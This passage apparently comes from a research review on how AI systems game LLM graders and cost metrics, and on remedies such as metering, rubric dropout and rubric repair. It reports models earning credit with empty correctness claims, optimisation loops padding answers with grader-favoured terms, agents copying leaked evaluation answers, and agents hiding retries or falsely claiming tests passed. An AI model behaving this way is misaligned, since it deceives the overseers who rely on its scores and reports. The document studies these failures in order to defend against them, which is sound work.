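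The researchers then had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims of correctness alone. The baseline's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's barely moved, from 0.894 to 0.889. The grader had the whole answer both times, so missing evidence does not explain the drop. Quinn and colleagues found the same over-crediting in graders of agent runs, but here training rewarded the model for provoking it.

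Once these claims earned full marks, the grader was no longer much use for training. The algorithm compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. By step 600, all eight received full credit on 41 percent of questions, so the rubric score gave the algorithm no basis for preferring any answer on those questions.

The habit may have started with the stronger model, which was prompted to maximise the rubric score. When the researchers instead asked only for a complete answer, a different shortcut appeared. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the model replied with instructions for writing an answer, such as providing a quantitative example, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6 percent of the answers as outlines of this kind, though it can also flag legitimate advice. Stricter marking cut the average score from 0.677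 to 0.362.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. In the paper's final comparison, GPT-4o-mini was given similar warnings about empty claims and graded answers to held-out science questions. The baseline models scored 0.682 and 0.815. Those scores may come from earlier in training, or the two graders may differ on what counts as an empty claim.

The equivalent for an agent is to state falsely in its closing message that the tests passed. If the grader reads only that message, the false claim is harder to catch than a missing derivation.

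### Rewriting prompts to suit the grader

A score can have similar effects without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automatic prompt revision for agents that review contracts and for a model that rates code. In each loop, one model rewrites the instructions, and the software runs the test again and keeps the change if the score doesn't fall.

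In one test of contract review, an LLM grader compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The optimisation loop detected that the grader favoured certain terms, and it instructed the agent to start every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision at finding problems did not change.

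The suites that marked explanations separately had at most 19 cases, so the 23.1 percent must be 3 out of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0 percent, so the two runs must have marked different numbers of explanations. Even with so few cases, the rise is too large to dismiss, and the changed prompt explains it well.

Two other incidents came from errors outside the grader's judgment:

- **An empty rubric.** One loop was revising the rubric of a code-quality grader, and its score was the average distance from reference ratings on a five-point scale. A revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the grader's real scores had been, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop adopted the empty rubric.
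- **Deleted tax rules.** A data error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it. The loop then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

In both cases the loop changed the system based on a wrong number. Wahi now lets fixed mechanical checks overrule an LLM's approval of a revision. The incidents come from Wahi's own systems, and Wahi selected them because something had gone wrong, so they show what can happen but not how often.

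### Revising on a grader's complaints

A model can also revise an answer after reading a grader's comments. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions contain constraints that a program can check. They started with 1,080 answers that together met 84 percent of 1,664 constraints. The model that wrote the answers then revised them under different conditions, and the program checked them again.

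When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 constraints and broke 56, which raised the share of constraints it met to 87 percent. When given complaints from a grader that had seen only the answers, it fixed 90 but broke 331, about six times as many as without complaints, and the share fell to 70 percent. With complaints from a grader that had also seen the instructions, the share was 88 percent, barely better than with no complaints. With an exact list of the failed constraints, it was 90 percent.

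Of the 331 broken constraints, the grader had wrongly flagged 185 and had not mentioned the other 146. Those 146 resemble the neglect that the economic models predict, because the model broke them while editing something the grader had flagged.

In a subset of 300 answers, the share of constraints met fell with each round of complaints, from 85.1 percent to 73.1, then 70.6, then 68.3 percent. In another run, reducing the pressure by acting only on the most serious complaint cut the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

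The grader in the main test had less information than most graders, since it was given neither the user's request nor the constraints. In an exploratory run, a grader that had the request but not the constraints did nearly as much damage. Results on other tasks were less clear. On questions with source material, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with a grader that had the question but not the source, and by 3.0 points when the model was told to revise but given no complaints. That difference is too small to separate the two. On school arithmetic, telling the model to revise without giving it complaints did the most damage, changing 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones.

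The model was following bad advice, and the experiment did not reward it for raising a score, so this isn't strictly teaching to the test. But it shows that gaps in a grader's information can make the work itself worse, even within a few rounds and with no training.

### Picking one answer from several

Selection changes only which answer the user receives. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested selection on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a service where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random.

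The grader's scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference ratings, which many teams would accept. But using those scores to pick the best of four answers to a question captured only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which questions tended to get good answers, which doesn't help with choosing between answers to the same question. Among those answers, the correlation was only 0.27, and two-thirds of the pairs had tied scores.

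The selected answers were still better on average than random ones, so the grader did not harm quality. But the developer generates four answers and discards three, and the answer the user receives doesn't show that the others existed. Like the retrying agent's deleted attempts, the discarded answers are hidden computation, and with a weak grader they improve quality only a little. Landesberg's test covers a single round of selection and doesn't show what would happen if a developer then trained the model on the selected answers.

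### Whether hidden waste grows

None of these experiments shows hidden waste growing under a grader that sees only outputs and logs. The training studies graded single written answers, not agent runs with tools, and the growth they measured was in text the grader could read. In both of Mahmoud's fields, though, answers lengthened more under the weak grader than under the strong one, with otherwise identical training settings.

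Longer output and private reasoning can both be useful. The models that Wang, Shi and colleagues trained with their own method wrote longer science answers than GPT-5 and scored higher. In the answers the researchers inspected, the extra text included intermediate derivations, stated assumptions and checks of units. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K3 solved fewer tasks without private reasoning, though extra effort on tasks the model could already solve only added cost.

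In Mahmoud's runs, longer visible answers scored higher because they met more criteria, whereas hidden reasoning or retries raise an outcome score only by making success more likely. Other parts of the training set-up can also limit length. Wang, Shi and colleagues, for example, penalised answers that ran too long. The experiments on visible answers lend some support to the earlier prediction that training rewards computation that helps, but by too little to justify the amount used. They give little reason to expect computation that achieves nothing to grow steadily.

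Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one agent from the same starting point, rewarding some for success alone and others for success minus a penalty for computation. They would have to measure all the computation the agents used, including deleted attempts and jobs on other machines. Higher total use alone would not show waste, because the extra computation might have been worth it. They would also need to rerun the trained agents with tighter computation limits and weigh the value of any lost successes against that of the computation saved.

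## Showing the grader more and metering resources directly

The measurements such an experiment needs would also help in everyday evaluation. Developers can give a grader the evidence it lacked when it missed a fault, and can use software to measure an agent's resource use if the grader misjudges it. Both remedies depend on a record that the agent cannot change.

### From the run to the report

While the agent repairs the login check, the harness can record each command, with its time, output and any error, before the agent receives the result. It should store the record where the agent has no permission to write. A gateway between the harness and the model provider can count the tokens in every model call, including calls by sub-agents. The operating system can count processor time for the whole sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works. That total includes programs launched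 from a script and attempts the agent later deleted.

The developer also has to keep the agent away from the evaluation's own files. Wahi describes early runs in which the workspace still held results from previous evaluations. Agents found the files, read the expected answers and copied them out, scoring 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-review cases. In a clean workspace the score was 68.1 percent. (The clean runs also took away the agents' tools, so the leak may not explain the whole gap.)

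Programs then check whatever has an exact answer, such as whether the tests pass, whether the agent ran them after its last edit, and which files it changed. How reliable these checks are depends on what the program compares. Reviewers in Dong and colleagues' audit of recorded failures found no wrong verdicts in 24 WorkArena runs, where the checker reads particular fields in a database. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks whose checker often matches text, 5 of 23 recorded failures were in fact valid results.

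Programs can also score qualities that normally need a reader, though less dependably. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had language models translate written criteria, such as coherence, into Python functions. The fastest set took about 0.009 seconds per evaluation, against 1.7 seconds for a grader with 30 billion parameters. The test was to pick the better of two responses, so guessing gives 50 percent:

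| Task | Best set of programs | GPT-5.5 reading the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 91% | 90% |
| General assistance | 75% | 79% |
| Health questions | 53% | 64% |

Each figure for the programs is the best of nine versions on the same data, so it overstates their performance, and on health questions even the best version did barely better than guessing. Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to trigger the checks without serving their purpose. Programs are safer for checking facts in the record than for judging the quality of prose.

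The grader judges the remaining criteria from selected evidence, and it should write its reasons before its score. In Wahi's tests on 54 folders of code, this change of order raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6 to 51.9 percent, a gain of only five folders. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric had produced no gain. A model had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 folders.

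The final report lists cost next to quality without merging them. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, recommends publishing cost, response time and log completeness along with the success rate. It also says evaluations tend to hide the cost of retries.

### How much evidence to supply

A grader may not need all of a long log. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers to questions from RAGTruth. They always gave the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the question and a list of error types to look for, but varied the source material.

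| Source material given to the grader | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim (11% of the text) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| All of it, with numbered sentences and a citation required for each complaint | about 92% | 2.88 |

With only the selected sentences, 11 percent of the source, the grader kept 98 percent of the recall it had with the full source. It also produced more false alarms, and the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Giving the grader everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false alarms. The recall figures rely on the lenient method of matching complaints to errors, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute values.

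Extra material did less harm than wrong material. Placing the true source among two to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. When the researchers replaced the true source with the one for a different question, false alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when there was no source at all.

A reference answer can mislead a grader too. On news summaries, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the original article and 0.618 when it also had a correct summary written by a person. The grader apparently treated anything missing from that summary as an error. Adding the reference answer helped on questions with only one right answer. Most agent tasks can be done in several ways, so showing the grader one exemplary run could lead it to mark down other sound approaches.

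A summary of the log may not be enough either. When Kumar and colleagues had the grader restate a long source before judging, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

None of these tests used agent logs. In a log, selecting evidence by its closeness to a claim would miss attempts the agent deleted and checks it never ran, because the agent makes no claim about them. A developer can cover such cases by always showing the grader every change to data, every error message, the required actions that the programs failed to find, and the metered totals. The developer can then use the claims in the agent's closing message to choose which other parts of the log to include.

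### Grading every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a grader can follow a whole run. The benchmark has 305 tasks for agents that operate a Linux desktop, such as building a spreadsheet and then a report and slides based on it. Each task has about nine interdependent subgoals. Annotators went through one recorded run per task, 55 steps on average. For each step, they marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The annotation took more than 5,000 person-hours.

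LLM graders then received each run, with all its screenshots, in one request. In the table, "final status" is the share of subgoals where the grader and the annotators agreed on whether the subgoal was completed. The progress and feasibility columns give F1 averaged over the yes and no answers, where 100 is perfect.

| Grader, at maximum reasoning effort | Final status | Progress of a step | Feasibility | Cost of grading 305 runs |
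|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person | 95.6% | 94.1 | 91.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.1% | 74.7 | 61.9 | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.9% | 69.2 | 62.0 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.2% | 52.8 | 58.9 | $15.45 |

The graders were nearly as good as a second person at deciding what the agent had finished. They were much worse at deciding whether a step had helped, the judgment that matters most for waste. Luna scored 52.8, not far above the roughly 41 a grader would get by always answering yes. The graders also underestimated how often a subgoal was impossible. Annotators marked 15.3 percent of steps as aimed at an impossible subgoal, while Sol marked only 5.1 percent.

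A better grader would not fully solve this, because the annotation rules count a check as progress only if it moves the work forward, for instance by exposing a mistake. Under these rules, about 40 percent of all steps made no progress, but that figure includes worthwhile checks that found nothing.

Most of the grading cost comes from reading the log. Sol cost $0.82 per run at maximum effort and $0.62 with reasoning switched off, because each run came to about 145,000 input tokens either way. Running Luna as the agent cost only $0.51 per task, so having Sol read the log would cost more than the work itself. At these rates, grading 100,000 training runs would cost about $82,000 with Sol or $5,000 with Luna, whose judgments of progress were poor.

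A request could reach 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large, so the results are little evidence of how other graders would perform. Text logs would be smaller. A developer could also have a cheap program or grader screen every run and use the expensive grader only on the doubtful ones.

### Checks that an LLM's approval cannot override

Fixed rules can protect the optimisation loop itself. Wahi built a system for revising prompts in which one model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews the draft. None of them can apply it. Before the review, software runs four checks:

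- The edit adds no more than a set number of examples.
- It changes no more than a set number of instructions.
- It does not tell the agent to read files, browse or run commands.
- The revised prompt still parses, and the required output format is unchanged.

The system applies an edit only if it passes all four checks and the reviewing model approves it. It then keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before. The reviewing model can therefore block an edit that passes the checks, but can't override a failed check.

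In about 50 iterations on ten sets of test cases, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals, which sound like 13 averted failures. The details are less impressive:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a deliberately impossible case | 1 |

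The six edits that lowered the pass rate had satisfied both the fixed checks and the reviewer, and only rerunning the cases exposed them. One had cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The two rejections over examples may have been false alarms, since the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed only one. The placeholder is the empty rubric that an early version of the loop adopted. Wahi says elsewhere in the paper that only a person caught it, so it seems not to belong in a count of automatic rejections. That leaves three clear cases of a fixed check stopping a bad edit before it took effect. There was no comparison run without the checks, so we don't know how much damage they prevented.

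The final check, on the pass rate, is only as reliable as the scores it uses, and for many of these cases those scores came from an LLM grader. An edit that told the agent to use terms the grader scores highly could pass all four checks and raise the pass rate. The checks are still worth having because they add almost nothing to the number of tokens used. In one run with 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases used about 45 million.

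### Four ways to count cost

Once software has measured an agent's resource use, a developer can subtract a penalty for each unit used. In the hidden-retry example, a success is worth 10 and an attempt costs 1, so if a success earns one point, the matching penalty is 0.1 per attempt. The last column below shows the result if the harness sees only the submitted attempt and penalizes every run for just one attempt.

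| Agent | Success rate | Average attempts | Net value | Score, all attempts metered | Score, one attempt visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.500 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Three at once | 0.875 | 3 | 5.75 | 0.575 | 0.775 |
| Four at once | 0.938 | 4 | 5.38 | 0.538 | 0.838 |
| Eight at once | 0.996 | 8 | 1.96 | 0.196 | 0.896 |
| Up to eight, one at a time | 0.996 | 1.99 | 7.97 | 0.797 | 0.896 |

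When every attempt is metered, the score is the net value divided by ten. Among agents that start all their attempts together, three attempts is again the best choice. The penalty also gives different scores to the agent that stops at its first success and the one that always makes eight attempts. Without metering, every agent loses the same 0.1, so the ranking does not change.

The penalty can be approximate. The k-th simultaneous attempt adds 0.5ᵏ to the chance of success, so any penalty between 0.0625 and 0.125 leads to three attempts. But the right penalty depends on the task. If a success were worth 1,000, the right penalty would be 0.001 and the best choice would be nine attempts, for a net value of 989. A penalty of 0.1 would still stop the agent at three, for a net value of 872.

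A hard budget limits resource use without setting a price on it. Xu describes deployed agents that work under explicit limits on time, tokens, tool calls and side effects. A limit of three attempts gives the best result for the agent that starts them together. It would lower the net value of the agent that makes one attempt at a time from 7.97 to 7.00, because it rules out a fourth attempt, which that agent makes only when the first three have failed. A budget prevents runaway resource use but doesn't encourage agents to use less than the limit.

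Another approach is to score efficiency only among successes, as in the ride-hailing benchmark. This stops an agent from looking efficient by giving up at once, but it leaves out the resources used on failures. Wang and colleagues report the average number of steps an agent took on each subgoal it completed. By that measure, Qwen 3.5 122B (6.4 steps) was more efficient than Claude Opus 5 (7.2). But Qwen completed 43 percent of the feasible subgoals it attempted and Opus 86 percent, so Qwen's successes were probably the easier ones. On feasible subgoals they failed, Qwen took 63 steps on average and Opus 10.5. If every failed run scores zero, training doesn't reward an agent for stopping early on a hopeless task.

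The last option is to leave the two numbers separate and plot them. An agent is on the quality-cost frontier if no other agent does at least as well for less money. Six of the 14 agents that Wang and colleagues tested are on it:

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Token cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 32.1% | $0.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | $0.51 |
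| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | $2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | $4.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | $5.60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, at 74.8 percent and $9.56, is far from the frontier. Moving from Luna to Opus 4.8 costs $5.09 more per task and completes 3.3 more tasks per hundred, so each additional success costs about $154. Some users would pay that and others wouldn't, which is a good reason to publish the frontier instead of a combined score. The difference in completions is only about ten tasks out of 305, so grading errors could affect it.

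A frontier works well for choosing among finished agents, but training usually needs a single number, so the developer eventually has to set a penalty rate or a limit on resource use. Penalizing total metered resource use, with a hard budget as a backstop, seems the most defensible combination, provided the penalty rate reflects what a success is worth.

### When the meter becomes the target

A penalty discourages whatever the software counts. Suppose the harness deducts 0.1 per command instead of per attempt. An agent that retries one attempt at a time issues about two commands on average and scores 0.797. An agent that launches all eight attempts from one script issues only one command and scores 0.896. The two agents tied without a penalty, so the per-command penalty makes matters worse by favouring the one that uses four times the resources. The first agent could also put its retries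 in a script, but that would only restore the tie.

Real agents already differ in how much they pack into a step. In the desktop tests, Kimi K3 took 42 steps per task to Luna's 60, but produced about 126,000 output tokens to Luna's 41,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3 puts several actions into each step. Nothing indicates that its developers trained it to keep steps down, but a penalty on steps would reward this style whether or not it saved any resources.

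Measuring resource use more directly leaves an agent fewer ways to avoid the meter. Processor time for the whole sandbox includes the eight scripted attempts, and a gateway's token count includes reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't show. An agent with internet access could still start a job on another machine, so the developer has to block that route or meter it too. The developer can also use random audits to look for resource use that the meters miss.

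Metering can also make a model more likely to neglect anything that uses resources and earns no credit. A penalty for each tool call at Mohammadi's refund desk, for example, would reward skipping the eligibility check. A developer who meters resources should also have a program fail any run that omits a required check, and could exempt that check from the penalty.

### Penalties on the length of reasoning

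Reasoning tokens are the resource that developers most often try to reduce through training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three methods:

- *ThinkPrune* sets a hard limit on the length of each training attempt.
- *L1* gives the model a target length and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from it, in either direction. In outline, the reward is correctness − α·|length − target|, where α sets the strength.
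- *Group length penalty* has the model answer the same question several times and compares the length of each answer with the shortest and longest in the group.

These methods probably behave differently as training continues. A hard limit stops encouraging shorter answers once every attempt fits within it, while a group penalty keeps favoring the shorter ones as long as the answers differ in length, even if they have all become short.

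Large cuts in token use need not reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that its own method cut the output of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters from 5,890 to 2,023 tokens, while accuracy rose from 40.7 to 42.3 percent. The paper suggests that shorter reasoning is less likely to hit the token limit before reaching an answer, so part of the gain may come from the limit itself. Rival methods applied to the same model either lost a lot of accuracy or saved few tokens, so the result depends heavily on the method used.

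An explicit length penalty may also discourage useful exploration, according to *ConMax* (2026). *ConMax* instead trains a model to shorten long reasoning and rewards it for preserving the chain of argument. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) reports that this method cut tokens by 43 percent and accuracy by 0.7 percent. Neither this result nor the one for the small Qwen model shows how a simple per-token penalty would affect an agent that uses tools.

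Shorter reasoning also gives a grader less to read. *Shorthand for Thought* argues that methods that remove, shorten or hide steps sacrifice interpretability, as does replacing words with internal numerical representations. Its own method instead merges common sequences of words into single tokens, which lowers the token count while keeping the text readable.

Length penalties may make reasoning less informative as well as shorter. They could reduce its faithfulness (how well it reflects the way the model reached its answer) and its monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from it). *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* concludes, as its title states, that such harm is not inevitable, though it may still occur in particular cases. A developer who penalises long reasoning can test for it by planting known faults in runs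 before and after training, and checking whether a grader still finds as many of them from the shorter text.

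## Making the score harder to learn and auditing what it omits

Fuller evidence and better measurements help only with what someone has decided to record. Developers can also make the score less predictable, repair it when a model exploits it, stop training before it does harm, or inspect a random sample of runs in depth. These remedies address the parts of a model's process that graders can't see only if they can protect qualities that nobody measures.

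### A test the developer cannot predict

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game between an evaluator and a company that develops models. Society needs a model to do well on many tasks, each weighted by how much it matters. The evaluator wants a high weighted average over all of them but has tests for only some. The company wants a high published score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks, then the company chooses a model, and then the evaluator runs the test.

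If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the company chooses the model that does best on that list. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any such list, this can be the wrong model. They prove this by adding an unlisted task that a different model does best and that is important enough to outweigh everything else. A fixed list can still work well when performance on the missing tasks improves along with performance on the listed ones, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on the missing tasks.

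Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection. The company doesn't know what the collection contains, so it maximises its expected score over the tasks it thinks might come up. Say the evaluator can test whether code is correct and readable but not whether it is secure. If the company believes there is a 20 percent chance of a security test, it gives security a fifth of the weight in its decision, even though that test could never have come up.

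The model the company chooses can fall short of the best model by at most 4B times the distance between the company's beliefs and the true task weights. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The distance is half the sum, over all tasks, of the absolute difference between the probability the company gives a task and that task's true weight. If the company's beliefs match the true weights, it chooses the best model.

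A private random test can therefore protect a quality that nobody measures, but only while the company believes that quality might be tested. Every published result gives the company more evidence about which tests really exist.

### How the secret leaks

A score based on one task is very noisy. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, as long as the collection is much larger than k, but it also reveals k tasks in every round. For N tasks in all, Truong and colleagues show that after t rounds the loss is at most

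4Bkt / (kt + N)

The company starts with correct beliefs and revises them after each round. By round t, what it has seen accounts for a share kt/(kt + N) of its beliefs, and its original beliefs account for the rest. The distance from the true weights is then at most that share, and multiplying by 4B gives the bound. With N = 100:

| Tasks revealed per round | After 2 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 20 rounds |
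|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08B | 0.23B | 0.67B |
| 5 | 0.36B | 0.92B | 2B |

The last figure is uninformative, because no model can fall more than B short of the best one. The bound stops being useful once the evaluator has revealed more than N/3 tasks, which happens in the seventh round at five tasks per round.

The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The company must know that all N tasks exist, start with the right view of their importance, and hold that view as firmly as N observations would justify. It must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and optimise perfectly, and the evaluator must keep drawing from the same distribution. A company that held its initial view less firmly would learn that distribution sooner.

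The evaluator can respond by adding tests in areas it covers poorly. Truong and colleagues simulated this using 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The questions drew on eight skills, and the evaluator began with questions on only four of them. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never corrected its test, and it grew faster when each round revealed more questions. If the evaluator did correct its test, the loss rose at first and then fell.

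Fixing a test's omissions depends on finding them, for instance from users' reports of failures or a review of which languages and skills the test covers. This can be slow. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### From a company to a model in training

A company can read about a benchmark, guess what its private part contains and prepare for it. Reinforcement learning does not prepare a model this way, because it adjusts the model's weights only in response to scores on attempts the model has made. If security never affects a score, training does not encourage it. A model that reasons about how it might be graded could behave more like the company, but the theorems do not establish that it would.

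Leakage carries over much more easily. Training exposes the model to the grader's scores many thousands of times, so the model can learn any consistent pattern in the grader's scoring. Varying the criteria between training steps might slow this down.

### Training on part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered medical and scientific questions whose rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average. At each training step, the software removed a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria, always leaving at least three, and computed the reward from the rest. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training.

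The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divided the result by the group's standard deviation, and reinforced the answers with above-average rewards. The grader had to apply the same criteria to all 16 answers for the comparison to be meaningful.

Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that played no part in training, scored the model's answers to questions from two other benchmarks, using their full rubrics. The table gives its average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

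| Field and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are fairly convincing because dropout helped at every model size, but the medical gains are less certain. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model with 50 percent dropout twice. The table shows the run that averaged 26.2. The other averaged 23.1, slightly below the model trained without dropout, so the largest medical gain did not replicate.

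Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B model's score peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. By step 600 it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping training near the peak would have helped more, since the model scored 67.5 there even without dropout.

Some rubrics have several criteria that check nearly the same requirement. If ordinary dropout gives each criterion a 50 percent chance of removal, a requirement repeated in three criteria disappears completely only one time in eight. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain, from the 4B medical model, was measured against the weaker of two ordinary-dropout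 runs. Against the stronger run, the block-dropout model would have scored 0.3 points lower.

It isn't obvious why dropout should work. Every criterion is present equally often over many steps, so dropout doesn't change the relative size of the average push towards each one before the division by the standard deviation. Dropout does add noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts more than the learning of better answers, but they present it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

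Whatever the mechanism, dropout only samples from criteria that someone has already written. If none of them mentions discarded attempts, those attempts have no weight in any of the random subsets.

Randomness also makes scores harder to compare, which matters when people use them to choose between models. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and turns a rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every answer. With evidence requirements and calibration on 200 human-scored examples, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human essay markers to 0.71, from 0.44 with a simpler method that had no calibration, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two approaches are compatible, because a developer can train on random parts of a rubric and still evaluate with all of it, as Yang and colleagues did.

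### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes before a model finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. A language model attacks the rubric by writing a bad answer that meets every criterion. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

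In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers measured the quality of the rubrics using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A grader using rubrics written in a single attempt preferred the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs. With the repaired rubrics it did so 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

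Three small models trained with the repaired rubrics outperformed models trained with rival rubrics on 13 of 15 measures, often by small margins. The evidence that they exploited the grader less is indirect. They kept their lead on every measure that corrected for length and style, which suggests that the lead didn't come from padding, but the researchers did not track undeserved credit during training.

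### Updating the rubric during training

A model may find loopholes that no attacker thought of. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore revise the rubric as training goes on. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a good reference answer to each question with the rubric in view, and two other models check it. During training, an LLM judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with this reference. What happens next depends on what the judge finds:

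- If the answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. An answer that violates a prohibition scores zero, however many other criteria it meets.
- If it finds no exploitation, the judge picks the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion.

In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, and the model returned Python code. The original rubric asked only for "a script", so the judge added a rule against programming scripts. In another, a criterion asked for specific studies on music and plant growth, and the model satisfied it with a general discussion. The judge changed the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments.

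Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters for 300 steps and measured how often another model preferred its answers to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With two general rules against exploitation, the decline started around step 220. With CARE, the win rate was still rising near the end and reached 47 percent. This comparison may favour CARE because it used GPT-4.1's reference answers to revise the training rubrics. However, CARE also beat the fixed rubric on three separate benchmarks.

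Both kinds of revision contributed. With only the sharper criteria, the win rate rose quickly and then declined after about step 200. With only the repairs, it levelled off at a lower value. Reference answers also helped, since human reviewers agreed with 99.1 percent of the judge's repair decisions when it had one and with 67.1 percent when it did not. About a third of the repairs made without a reference answer were therefore questionable, and a mistaken prohibition is very harmful because it gives good answers a score of zero.

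The updates also take effect slowly, because a revised rubric applies only when its question comes up again, about 94 steps later in this experiment. Each question therefore came up only about three times in 300 steps.

Unlike dropout, RubricArmor and CARE can protect a quality that the original rubric left out by measuring it, but they can detect only defects that show up in an answer. Revising a rubric for replies could not catch the skipped eligibility check at Mohammadi's refund desk, because skipping it left the reply unchanged. An attacker and a judge that worked with complete runs might find the missing check, but neither experiment tried this.

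### Knowing when to stop

The largest losses come late in training, so a developer could stop early, but the training grader's score doesn't show when to stop. In the 8B medical run without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept climbing to 72.

A held-out grader like Claude gives a more useful signal. It cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so the developer can afford to run it every 20 steps but not on every training answer. The developer should keep its scores out of the reward and have another grader or people judge the chosen version of the model. Choosing the version that a grader scores highest is a mild form of selection, so that score will tend to be a little too high.

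Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how differently the model answers with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt, as an average log-probability per token.
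3. Calculate the same figure for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3, and average over all the answers.

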